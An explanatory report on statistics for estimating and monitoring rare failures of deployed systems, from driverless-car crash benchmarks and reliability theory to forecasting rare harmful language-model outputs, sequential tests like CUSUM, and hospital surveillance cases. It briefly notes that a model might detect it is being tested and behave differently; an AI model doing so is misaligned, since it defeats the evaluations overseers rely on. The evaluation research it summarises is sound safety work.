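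Some analysts object that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026). The benchmark partly addresses this because it covers the same areas, and Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. But it doesn't adjust for the time of day and includes no data from snowy cities. It also excludes freeways, where Waymo says its mileage is still limited, so these figures don't show how its cars handle freeway closures.

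The human benchmark also accounts for most of the difference between cities. Waymo's figures show 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco but only 65% fewer in Los Angeles. Its cars had similar rates in both cities, at 0.67 and 0.86 injury crashes per million miles, but it estimates the human rates at 6.71 and 2.49. Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher whom Waymo quotes, finds the results consistent across locations and says the methods were developed with significant attention to making the comparison fair.

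The overall result for injuries would hold after most of these corrections. Waymo's estimate of the human rate would have to be nearly five times too high before the advantage stopped being statistically significant. For deaths, or for an improvement of 10 or 20%, a much smaller error in the benchmark could change the conclusion.

However, a deployment decision concerns the version now on the road, and Waymo's totals combine many software releases. Waymo points out that most of the miles are recent and that splitting them by release would leave too few for each one. But a defect introduced in last week's update would barely show in the totals for 271 million miles.

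### What a clean record promises

Even if nothing about a system changes, a clean past promises less about the future than one might hope. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what an observer should expect from software that has run for a time $t_0$ without failing, if that run is the only evidence. They start from a prior that represents ignorance of the failure rate. For each possible rate, one can calculate the chance that the software survives a further time $t$. Averaging over the rates, with more weight on those that make the clean run likely, gives

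$$P(\text{no failure for a further time } t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

For $t = t_0$ this is one half. Without other evidence, a chatbot that has gone a year without a certain failure has an even chance of going another year without it, and a 92% chance of going another month. An observer would need to see 19 years without the failure to be 95% sure that the next year will be free of it too.

This result agrees with the rule of three. Under the same prior, the failure rate has a 5% probability of exceeding $3/t_0$, so the 95% bound can be read as a probability here. The odds are even because many rates below that bound are still high enough to produce a failure soon.

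Littlewood and Strigini were thinking of aircraft, for which a common requirement was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. If testing were their only evidence, engineers would have to observe a billion hours without a failure, or more than 100,000 years, to have a 50% chance that the next billion would also be free of failures. If they need a typical time to failure of a million hours but can test for only 1,000, they essentially have to believe the million-hour figure before they start testing.

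Repairing faults during the test helps, but with diminishing returns, because the faults that show up most often are removed first. In one command-and-control system, the total test time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. A repair may also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule that out except to run the repaired software for a long time.

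*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) keeps the original argument but rejects a common reading of it, that testing can never support a failure probability below some fixed figure such as 1 in 10,000. The limit depends on how many tests can be run, and fast computers have made it practical to run many more simulated ones. When a tester can run a billion simulated trials, the main doubt shifts from the sample size to whether the simulation matches reality and whether the program that checks the results detects every failure.

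### Adding what one already knew

Engineers rarely start from ignorance, because they have inspected the design and tested its parts, and may know how similar systems performed. A track record alone adds only moderate confidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all $n$ of its previous uses, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After nine successes that is 91%, which is far from certain enough if a failure could kill someone.

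The standard way to combine earlier knowledge with test results is Bayes' theorem, which needs a prior probability for every possible failure rate. Nobody has good grounds for such a detailed opinion, and when failures are rare, the invented details can determine the answer. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by using *conservative Bayesian inference*. The engineers state only what they can defend, such as "we are 90% confident that this car is 100 times safer than human drivers". The method then uses whichever prior compatible with that statement gives the least confidence in the car after the test.

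If the test produced no failures, the least favourable prior puts 90% probability on the car being exactly 100 times safer than humans and 10% on it being just worse than humans, where a bad car is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. The odds in favour of the good car start at 9 to 1, and the engineers need 19 to 1 to be 95% confident. Each mile without a death is slightly more likely with the good car, and about 69 million such miles are enough to raise the odds to 19 to 1. That is a quarter of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock required.

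If the engineers are only 10% confident at the start that the car is good, they need 476 million miles without a failure. This is more than the simple calculation requires, because that calculation leaves out how confident they were at the start.

The reduction in testing is justified only if the initial 90% confidence is. In the first example, the road test raises confidence from 90% to 95%, and the rest comes from the engineers' earlier evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from a simple backup system that stops the car and that engineers can verify by conventional means. A chatbot has no equally obvious equivalent, although an output filter might serve the same purpose for some kinds of failure. A single death could also overturn strong confidence. A car at the human level is 100 times as likely as the good car to cause a death on a given mile, so one death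 would change the odds from 19 to 1 in favour of the good car to about 5 to 1 against it, and the fully conservative calculation gives even worse odds.

The same approach can estimate how much of the old evidence still counts after an update. Suppose the old version has driven those 69 million clean miles. If the engineers are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further test. If they are 99% sure, it needs about 19 million clean miles of its own, and if they are 80% sure, about 170 million. That last figure is more than the 69 million that a new car with a 90% prior of its own would need. Zhao and colleagues explain that the engineers have no such direct confidence in the new version, only a fairly weak belief that it is no worse than the old one.

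Evidence also loses value when the setting changes. In a worked example in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 1,000 scenarios without failure in one setting could replace only about 120 in another, even though the new setting contained fewer difficult situations. That ratio depends on the example's priors, so it doesn't apply generally. Operators can also gather evidence in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method that limits deployment at first and bases each expansion on a conservative estimate of the chance of operating without failure in the next period.

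In the mailing-list exchange with Derek Jones, Strigini still defended the simple calculation. He agreed that its assumption that nothing changes is normally wrong, but said it shows whether a safety claim would hold up even under the best conditions, and that many claims would not.

### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

Unlike testers of cars, testers of language models can put the same query to a model thousands of times, or directly calculate the probability of a given answer. A query that gets a safe answer once may still have a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting a dangerous one, and a count of observed failures does not include that probability.

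Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use it to predict what will happen at a much larger scale than they test. For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model's answer shows some unwanted behaviour, which they call the *elicitation probability*. They then measure how fast this probability rises across the ten queries where it is highest, and extend that trend to the queries with even higher probabilities that a larger sample would contain.

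If $p$ is the elicitation probability of the worst query among $n$, then plotting $-\log(-\log p)$ against $\log n$ should give a straight line. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies $-\log p$ by the same factor. In an invented example, the worst query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of a bad answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000, so $-\log p$ has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase, the worst query in 10,000 will have a 0.2% chance, and the worst in 100,000 a 1.7% chance. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, which shows that the largest values in samples from many distributions behave in one of only three ways. The forecast assumes one of these, the Gumbel distribution.

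To test the method on misuse, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all trying to get instructions for making it. They divided the queries into small sets for testing and large ones that stood in for deployment. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. For comparison, if 900 queries produced no bad answers, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1 in 300 on the rate of bad answers. That bound allows up to 300 bad answers in 90,000 and doesn't measure how bad the worst query is.

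Across all combinations of test and deployment size, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, which is a wide margin, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The largest misses mostly concerned tiny probabilities, so the average absolute error was below two percentage points. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, which is dangerous because it makes developers feel safer than they should. A simpler method, which fits a standard curve to all the queries instead of the ten worst, gave forecasts that were too low in 72% of cases. Relying on only ten queries, however, means that one unusual query can skew the whole fitted line.

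In most of these experiments, the unwanted behaviour was one specific harmful sentence, whose probability takes little compute to calculate. But real answers can be harmful in many wordings. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. The method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether at least one query would produce the keyword in more than half of its answers.

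The team also forecast total risk, the chance of at least one bad answer when each query gets a single reply. This risk can be high even if every query is nearly safe. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of a bad answer, the total risk is 63%, which an operator who checks only the worst query would miss.

The method mainly assumes that test queries resemble real ones. The experiments couldn't test this, because the same generator produced both sets. Real users find new purposes for a model, and attackers change their queries when the first ones fail. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release, and updating the forecast during deployment. They also extrapolated by a factor of at most a thousand or so, while a popular chatbot answers billions of queries. Forecasting at that scale also assumes that the same trend continues, though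 this is perhaps a milder assumption than supposing that a failure absent from the test will stay absent.

### Estimating small probabilities cheaply

Measuring these probabilities for full answers takes many samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first showed how much a single sample can miss. They put 313 harmful requests to five small models with safety training. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its most likely answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74%. For Phi-4, the figures were 1% and 27%.

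To estimate such small probabilities with fewer samples, they use *importance sampling*. They first make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations in a direction that makes it less likely to refuse. This version gives harmful answers so often that a few hundred samples contain plenty of them. Another model judges which answers are harmful. Each harmful answer is then weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to give a certain answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The weighted average estimates how often the original model gives harmful answers.

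This method matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. With ordinary sampling, 500 samples would usually contain no failures and give an upper bound of only 1 in 170. The method also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts, and the gains were largest where failures were rarest.

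The estimates depended heavily on wording. The team had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rephrasing. A tester who tried only the original would have reported a negligible risk, however precisely they measured it. Using many queries together was more informative, because estimates from 30% of the rephrased requests predicted the worst cases in the other 70% well, although these again came from the same source.

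Importance sampling needs access to the model's weights, so an outsider can't apply it to a closed model. Any mistakes the judge makes also affect the estimates. Angell and colleagues tested the method only on single exchanges with models that do not reason at length before answering, and an agent that works for hours has many more points at which a rare failure could begin. Any test is also weaker evidence about deployment if the model can detect that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result.

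## How can a failure rate be watched continuously without constant false alarms?

The rule of three holds only if the operator looks at the data once, and hardly anyone runs a deployed system that way. Operators typically check the failure count every day and may act on it each time, so every check could raise a false alarm by chance.

*Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) describes how the statistician Klim McPherson explained this problem to doctors. If researchers apply a test with a 5% false-alarm rate to a trial's accumulating data up to ten times, stopping at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm is about 19%. It would be 40% if each look used entirely new data, but successive looks share most of their data. With no limit on the number of looks, a false alarm becomes practically certain.

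McPherson's remedy was to apply the same stricter threshold at every look at the data. For ten looks, a threshold of 1.07% brings the overall false-alarm rate back to 5%. This works for a medical trial, which has a planned end, but is awkward for a chatbot that may run for years, because nobody knows how many looks there will be.

Starting a fresh count every week doesn't solve the problem either. If failures average one a week, an operator who acts on three or more will have a false alarm in 8% of weeks, or about four times a year. A *sequential test* is a statistical test whose error guarantee holds even if the operator checks the result after every new observation.

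### Scoring each failure as it comes

Abraham Wald developed the best-known sequential test, the *sequential probability ratio test*, for American weapons testing during the Second World War. The operator first chooses an acceptable failure rate $r_0$ and an unacceptable one $r_1$. At any moment, the test compares how well the two rates explain the data so far. If the system has failed $k$ times over an exposure $t$, the Poisson formula gives the probability of that count under each rate. Dividing the second probability by the first cancels everything except

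$$\frac{P(k \text{ failures at rate } r_1)}{P(k \text{ failures at rate } r_0)} = \left(\frac{r_1}{r_0}\right)^k e^{-(r_1-r_0)t}$$

The logarithm of this ratio serves as a running score. It rises by $\ln(r_1/r_0)$ with each failure and falls steadily with use.

Suppose one failure per 100,000 runs is acceptable for an AI agent, but three would be unacceptable. Each failure then adds $\ln 3$, or 1.10, to the score, and every 100,000 runs subtract 2.

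The operator also has to choose the likelihood ratio $A$ at which the alarm sounds. Every history that ends in an alarm is then at least $A$ times as likely under the bad rate as under the good one. Let $\alpha$ be the chance of a false alarm and $\beta$ the chance of missing a bad system. Together, these histories have probability $1-\beta$ under the bad rate and $\alpha$ under the good one, so $1-\beta$ must be at least $A\alpha$. Wald therefore set $A = (1-\beta)/\alpha$. The same reasoning gives a lower limit of $\beta/(1-\alpha)$, at which the operator accepts the system as good.

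With 5% false alarms and 10% misses, the upper limit is 18 and the lower one about 0.105. In logarithms, the alarm sounds at 2.89 and the system is cleared at −2.25. (These error rates are conventional, and an operator who knows what each mistake would cost can choose better ones.)

| Failures so far | Alarm if they occur within | Cleared if there are no more by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 113,000 runs |
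| 1 | – | 168,000 runs |
| 2 | – | 222,000 runs |
| 3 | 20,000 runs | 277,000 runs |
| 4 | 75,000 runs | 332,000 runs |
| 5 | 130,000 runs | 387,000 runs |

Two failures never trigger this alarm because together they add only 2.20 to the running total, which is below the alarm threshold. Three failures trigger it if they occur within about 20,000 runs. Each further failure extends that limit by 55,000 runs.

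At the bad rate, Wald's approximation gives an average of about 183,000 runs before a decision. The approximation doesn't account for the last failure usually pushing the score past the limit, and including this overshoot raises the average to about 210,000. The overshoot also puts the actual false-alarm rate a little below its target, at about 3.5%. To get the same error rates from a single check, an operator would have to wait for 392,000 runs and act on eight or more failures. The sequential test takes roughly half as long on average because it can stop early when the evidence is clear.

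The test takes longest to reach a decision when the true failure rate lies between the two chosen rates. At 1.8 failures per 100,000 runs, the score doesn't tend to rise or fall. A decision then takes more than 300,000 runs on average, and the alarm sounds about 40% of the time. That may be tolerable, since the operator never said whether a rate of 1.8 was acceptable.

### A score that never falls below zero

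Wald's test ends with a decision, which suits inspecting a batch of shells. A deployed system that was reliable in March can start failing more often in June, so its operator has to keep monitoring it after clearing it. Continuing the same score doesn't work, because a good record pushes it far below zero. After a million runs at the acceptable failure rate, the agent's score would be about −9. If the failure rate then tripled, the score would need more than 900,000 further runs to reach the alarm threshold.

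The *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which dates from the 1950s, avoids this by never letting the score fall below zero. For the same agent, the score after run $t$ is

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + 1.10\,x_t - 0.00002)$$

where $x_t$ is 1 if the run failed and 0 if it didn't. A long clean record leaves the score at zero, and the next failure counts in full.

However, a CUSUM has no fixed chance of a false alarm. If it runs long enough, it will raise an alarm even for a good system. Its designers therefore describe it by the average exposure between false alarms and by the *detection delay*, the exposure between a rise in the failure rate and the alarm. The alarm threshold determines both. The table gives exact averages for the agent when its failure rate rises from 1 to 3 per 100,000 at a moment when the score is zero.

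| Alarm threshold | Runs between false alarms | Detection delay | Failures during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 million | 190,000 runs | 6 |
| 5 | 23 million | 340,000 runs | 10 |
| 7 | 170 million | 490,000 runs | 15 |

Raising the threshold by two makes false alarms seven or eight times rarer and adds only about 150,000 runs to the detection delay. For an agent that does 100,000 runs a day, raising the threshold from 3 to 7 reduces false alarms from one a month to about one every five years, and lengthens the delay from two days to five. Most operators would probably prefer the higher threshold, unless each failure is very harmful.

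A CUSUM also does well at detecting the rise from 2% to 8% that the simulated regulatory monitor caught within a thousand tasks in only 45% of runs. With a threshold of 5, a CUSUM designed for that rise would detect it after about 90 tasks on average and give a false alarm about every 7,000 tasks. The comparison somewhat favors the CUSUM, because its design relies on knowing both rates in advance.

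The floor at zero also helps with software updates. Because the score can't fall below zero, a good record under the old version can't offset failures caused by a defect in the new one. But if the score is already at 4 when the update arrives, resetting it to zero would discard a warning about a problem the update may not have fixed.

### When nobody knows how bad the rise will be

Both methods require specifying an unacceptable rate. A vaccine regulator usually can't do this, because a new vaccine might double the risk of seizures or multiply the risk of a rare disorder by twenty. A test designed to detect a doubling reacts slowly to a twentyfold rise, but one designed for the larger rise may miss a doubling.

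The statistician Martin Kulldorff and colleagues therefore developed the *maximised sequential probability ratio test*, or MaxSPRT. At each look, it replaces the fixed unacceptable rate with whichever rate fits the data best. If the acceptable rate predicts $\mu$ failures by now and $k$ have occurred, the score is

$$k\ln\frac{k}{\mu} - (k-\mu)$$

when $k$ is larger than $\mu$, and zero otherwise. Choosing the best-fitting rate after seeing the data flatters the case against the product, so Wald's limits no longer apply. As *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains, analysts calculate a critical value before they start, from the error rate they want, the number of looks and the amount of data they expect at each one.

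Suppose the agent's operator plans to monitor it for a million runs, and ten failures would be expected at the acceptable rate. If the operator checks continuously and sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, the critical value is 3.47.

| Failures so far | Wald's test sounds if they occur within | MaxSPRT sounds if they occur within |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | 1,200 runs |
| 2 | never | 14,000 runs |
| 3 | 20,000 runs | 40,000 runs |
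| 4 | 75,000 runs | 75,000 runs |
| 5 | 130,000 runs | 116,000 runs |

MaxSPRT signals after two failures in quick succession, which would suggest a rate far above 3 per 100,000. It also signals after a single failure in the first 1,200 runs, which few operators would want. Vaccine analysts have sometimes required two or three events before any signal. Kulldorff and Silva, in *Sequential Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, found that this requirement can make detection more likely and, on average, faster at the same false-alarm rate. False alarms from early chance failures count toward the permitted rate, so a test that avoids them can use a lower critical value for the rest of the surveillance.

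This kind of monitoring is routine for vaccines. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* reviews its use in the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a US network of health organisations that works with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and adopted the approach in 2005. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* describes how South Korean researchers used MaxSPRT every month to compare the rate of each health problem after COVID-19 vaccination with its usual rate. When a signal appeared, they ran further analyses to check it.

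### Betting against the system

Unlike MaxSPRT, more recent methods don't need a planned end. They are easiest to understand as a game of chance.

Imagine a sceptic who starts with $1 and bets on every run of the agent. Her money triples whenever the agent fails and shrinks by 0.002% whenever it doesn't. If the agent fails exactly once per 100,000 runs, the game is fair, because the rare gains balance the steady losses. If it fails less often, she loses money on average. After $k$ failures over an exposure of $t$ hundred thousand runs, she has

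$$E_t = 3^k e^{-2t}$$

dollars, which is the ratio in Wald's test. A running total like this, from a game that is fair or unfavourable as long as the system is acceptable, is called an *e-process*.

By *Ville's inequality*, a gambler who starts a fair game with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. If the sceptic does reach $20, either the agent is worse than acceptable or something with a probability of at most 5% has happened. The operator can therefore sound the alarm at $20, check as often as they like, and stop or continue for any reason. In this example, three failures within 15,000 runs are enough to trigger the alarm.

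The guarantee also needs weaker assumptions than the Poisson model. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, reverses this bet to certify a system as good, and shows that the method remains valid when one run influences the next. The corresponding condition for the sceptic's alarm is that each run's chance of failure, given everything before it, stays at or below the acceptable rate.

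A supporter of the system can make the opposite bet, that it will not fail. With the agent's two rates, she gains a little from each clean run, loses two thirds of her money with each failure, and reaches $20 after 150,000 clean runs. The operator can then rule out a failure rate of 3 per 100,000. With the rule of three, 100,000 clean runs are enough for the same result. They would also be enough for a supporter who staked everything on there being no failures, but a single failure would leave her with nothing, while the more careful bettor can recover. Singh notes that such a certificate covers only behaviour during the assessment, so monitoring has to continue afterwards.

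A sceptic who doesn't know how bad the system might be can split her dollar between, say, 50 cents on a tripled failure rate and 50 cents on a tenfold one. Two failures in the first 10,000 runs would then bring her total to $24. Splitting the bet serves the same purpose as MaxSPRT, but she divides the money before seeing the data, so she needs no specially calculated critical value and no planned end. But if she spreads the money over too many possible rates, each bet is small and takes longer to pay off.

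The same game gives a running estimate of the failure rate. Each possible rate has a separate imaginary gambler betting against it, and the estimate includes only the rates whose gamblers have never reached $20. This range is called a *confidence sequence*. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rate at one planned look, while a confidence sequence has at least a 95% chance of containing it at every look, so it has to be wider. After ten failures in a million runs, the ordinary interval runs from 0.48 to 1.84 failures per 100,000. One standard way of spreading the bets gives a range from 0.34 to 2.23, about 40% wider. An operator who wants to publish an up-to-date failure rate every day should probably accept the extra width.

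These methods can also work on complaints. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) consider a database where people report harm from a particular system, such as an algorithm that decides on loans. The database doesn't show how many people had no problem, so it can't give a failure rate. But if a group makes up 20% of applicants and 35% of complaints, its share of complaints is 1.75 times its share of applicants. Dai and colleagues test this ratio for every group as reports arrive, and one of their two tests uses e-values, the building blocks of e-processes.

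A group might report harm more readily than others. If its number of reports per harm is at most 25% above average, then a ratio of 1.75 means its true rate of harm is at least 1.4 times the average. On real data about mortgage decisions and vaccine side effects, the method needed only a fraction of the data to find the groups that earlier analyses had identified. This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew which groups to expect, so it doesn't show how well the method would work on a new system. The method also can't detect a harm that affects every group equally.

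### Two scandals that nobody was monitoring

In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003) checked whether Wald's sequential test, adjusted for differences between patients, would have caught two British medical scandals early.

The first was children's heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary. According to the Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry, doctors there could see at the time that the unit's 1987 death rate after open-heart surgery on children under one was 26.5%, close to the national 21.8%. The unit's next report gave 37.9% for 1988, against a national figure of 22%. But a unit doing 30 such operations a year at the national death rate would have 11 or more deaths about one year in twenty by chance alone. With about a dozen specialist centres, at least one would have a year like that fairly often.

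Spiegelhalter and colleagues found that their test could have raised an alarm about Bristol once the 1991 national register of heart surgery came out. The test presumably had to wait for the register because it needs a national death rate for comparison. Between 1991 and 1995, infants at Bristol died after open-heart surgery about twice as often as at the other centres, so an alarm when the register came out might have saved some of them.

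The second case was Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered patients. A public inquiry identified 215 confirmed and 45 probable victims, most of them older women. Spiegelhalter and Best (2004), in *Shipman's statistical legacy*, report that a CUSUM-type test could in theory have detected him at the end of 1985, 13 years before his arrest. By then he had killed about 64 of them.

Nobody could have run this test in 1985, because data on individual doctors' death rates did not exist. In the 2003 analysis, the same test also gives a date of either 1985 or 1997, depending on the source of the data and on whose death rates count as normal.

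The test would also have flagged innocent doctors. When researchers applied CUSUMs to data on 1,009 family doctors from 1993 to 1999, Shipman and 11 others crossed the threshold. The other 11 had many patients in care homes, which probably explained their high death rates. If the same share of England and Wales's 27,000 family doctors had crossed it, more than 300 would have been under suspicion. Spiegelhalter and Best therefore recommend such tests as a screening tool to guide further investigation, starting with the quality of the data and the kind of patients a doctor has.

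The analysts also chose what they call reasonable limits after they knew which doctor and which hospital had turned out badly. This probably makes the tests look somewhat better than they would have been in use. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* describes a comparison with less hindsight, from Massachusetts. A tool applied Wald's test to 23,020 heart bypass operations, with the same error rates as in the agent example and a threshold of doubled odds of death. Over 83 hospital-years, it flagged six cases of high mortality at three hospitals, while the state's public reports had identified five at two hospitals.

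### Two hundred thousand charts

England later built a system that watches hospitals continuously. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes how the national regulator compared actual with expected deaths for about 1,200 groups of patients at 160 hospital organisations, which makes almost 200,000 possible CUSUMs. An AI company that tracks dozens of kinds of failure for thousands of customers would have a similarly large number to watch.

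At this scale, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce 10,000 false alarms at a single look. A threshold high enough to prevent all false alarms would miss real problems. The regulator instead tried to control the *false discovery rate*, the share of alarms that are false. Keeping it below 10% generally led to a threshold that an unremarkable hospital has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching, so the regulator adopted that figure for every chart. It also pooled groups with few patients. The system produced about 30 alerts a quarter, few enough for a team of people to investigate.

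Most of those alerts did not reveal bad care. Of 85 alerts between August 2007 and July 2008, the regulator pursued 42 with the hospital, after checking whether record-keeping or an unusual mix of patients explained the others. In 2009–2010, about 30% of the alerts it handled led to an improvement plan.

The best-known alarm came from Mid Staffordshire, a hospital organisation in the English Midlands, and it reflected a real problem. Stroke deaths there had been about as expected until the summer of 2007. Their CUSUM passed a first warning level of 3 in the third quarter of that year and the alarm level of 5 in the first quarter of 2008. Other causes of death had also been producing signals since mid-2007. The hospital repeatedly blamed the way it coded its records. An investigation that began in March 2008 found sustained excess mortality and many organisational failures. The CUSUM had detected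 the problem within a few quarters, and some of the remaining delay came from people accepting an innocent explanation. AI operators will often have such explanations too, because new users, odd prompts and faulty graders do cause many false alarms.

### Where the acceptable rate comes from

The strict guarantees of all these tests depend on a baseline failure rate that someone has to choose. If that baseline is wrong, a test can be mathematically valid and still be useless. For example, the CUSUM with a threshold of 5 gives a false alarm every 23 million runs when the agent fails once per 100,000. If the agent's ordinary rate is really 1.5 per 100,000, and the operator would have accepted that, unwanted alarms come every 2.9 million runs, about eight times as often.

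Operators can easily make an error of that size because they often estimate the baseline from a trial period with only a few failures. A new monitor should probably run at first without the power to stop the system, so that the operator can learn how often it raises an alarm in normal operation.

The baseline failure rate can also change. If users of a coding agent start giving it harder tasks, it will fail more often without having become any worse. The remedy is to estimate the risk of each case, as is done for doctors with elderly patients. In the agent's CUSUM, the score falls by 2 for every failure that the acceptable rate predicts. A task with ten times the usual risk should therefore subtract ten times the usual amount, so that failures on such tasks raise the score less over time. This depends on knowing which tasks are difficult. An operator who judges difficulty from the agent's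 failures may mistake a defect for a difficult task.

A baseline failure rate may seem to rise only because people have become better at recording failures. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes an early trial of weekly sequential tests on vaccines with known risks. Surprisingly to the team, the old whole-cell pertussis vaccine seemed to cause fewer seizures than its gentler replacement. The recorded seizure rate had been climbing for years, most likely because the participating organisations were collecting more data. A chatbot company that adds a button for reporting bad answers should expect its recorded failure rate to rise too, and needs a new baseline from that day.

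*Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that most sequential methods assume the data from earlier looks stay fixed, but health records often receive late corrections. AI failure counts also change when reports arrive weeks late or a company relabels old conversations with a better classifier. The operator can recalculate the score from the corrected history but can't undo last month's decision not to act, and the original error guarantee no longer strictly holds.

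### When warnings change the outcome

A failure rate is also harder to monitor when people act on what the AI system tells them. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) examines a model that predicts which patients will have to return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors who trust the model arrange follow-up appointments for patients with a high predicted risk. The more these appointments help, the more of those patients stay out of hospital, and the more false alarms the model appears to have raised.

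The bias can also hide a failure. Among patients who get no follow-up, the model's reassuring predictions look more accurate than they are, because doctors have already given follow-up to many of the risky patients. If only the patients without follow-up are monitored, it may take unnecessarily long to detect that the model has got worse.

Feng and colleagues compared several CUSUMs in simulations where the model's accuracy dropped after 500 patients. They set each one to have at most a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients. A naive version, which ignored the doctors' responses, was the fastest to detect a drop that affected all patients, partly because the model's apparent accuracy had already fallen as soon as doctors began to use it. In other scenarios it was among the slowest.

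The best results came from a monitor that checks whether the predicted risks are too extreme, given the treatment each patient received. It needs no model of how doctors choose treatments, but it assumes that the records contain everything relevant that influenced the choice. However, it may raise an alarm because of a small group of patients for whom the risk model was never accurate. Assigning treatments partly at random, which removes the bias by design, sped up detection in some scenarios and slowed it in others.

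The same thing can happen with AI agents and chatbots. If users stop giving an agent the tasks it handles badly, its failure rate falls even though the agent hasn't improved. If a filter passes risky conversations to a human, the failure count doesn't show what the chatbot would have said in them. For a harmless task, an operator can let a small random share of cases go ahead without the intervention and monitor those. Nobody should do that with people who are asking a chatbot about suicide, but the operator could save the chatbot's draft reply before the human takes over and have someone judge it without sending it.

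## When is one failure, or a handful, enough to act on?

Two failures are never enough to raise an alarm in Wald's test for the AI agent, however quickly they come, because the higher of the two failure rates the test compares is only three times the lower. But a defect can make a system fail a thousand times as often. An operator who has reason to suspect such a defect may need only one failure to act.

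### Updating on a single failure

Suppose a company has just updated an AI agent, and its engineers think there is a 1% chance that the update introduced a serious defect. The agent would fail about once in 1,000 uses with the defect and about once in a million without it. In its first 1,000 uses after the update, the agent fails once.

The Poisson formula gives a 37% chance of exactly one failure in 1,000 uses with the defect, and a 0.1% chance without it. The observed result is therefore about 368 times as likely if the defect exists. By Bayes' theorem, the engineers should multiply their starting odds, which were 1 to 99, by that ratio:

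$$\frac{1}{99} \times 368 \approx 3.7$$

Odds of 3.7 to 1 correspond to a probability of 79%. One failure has made the defect much more likely than not.

Now suppose the agent failed only once in 100,000 uses. The defect would have caused about 100 failures by then, and the chance of seeing just one is less than 1 in $10^{41}$, so the engineers can rule it out. One failure can therefore be a good reason to roll back an update on its first day but a poor one a month later.

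The odds of the defect change by the same likelihood ratio that Wald's test uses. Here, each failure multiplies them by 1,000, and every 1,000 uses multiply them by 0.37. The table gives the probability of the defect after one failure for three starting probabilities.

| Uses so far, with one failure | Started at 0.1% | Started at 1% | Started at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 27% | 79% | 98% |
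| 2,300 | 9% | 50% | 92% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 6% | 43% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

The starting probability matters a lot when there has been only one failure, and it is partly a guess. The best source for it is probably the company's own history. If 2 of its last 200 updates contained a serious defect, 1% is a reasonable start, though a complete rewrite should start higher than a change of wording. A second failure would settle most disagreements. If it also came within the first 1,000 uses, it would multiply the odds by another 1,000, and engineers who started between 0.1% and 10% would all end up above 99%. This assumes the second failure is independent of the first, which is often false.

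The long record in the second case rules out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 but not a milder defect. If the suspected defect causes one failure per 100,000 uses, then observing one failure in 100,000 uses raises the probability of that defect from 1% to about 4%. A record also contains almost no evidence about conditions that it didn't include. If the agent miscalculates dates only on February 29, then 100,000 uses in the autumn provide no evidence about that fault, because none of them took place on that date.

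### One defect in every copy

A driverless car's mistake is evidence about every car with the same software, while a human driver who misses a closure sign may just have been tired or looking at a phone.

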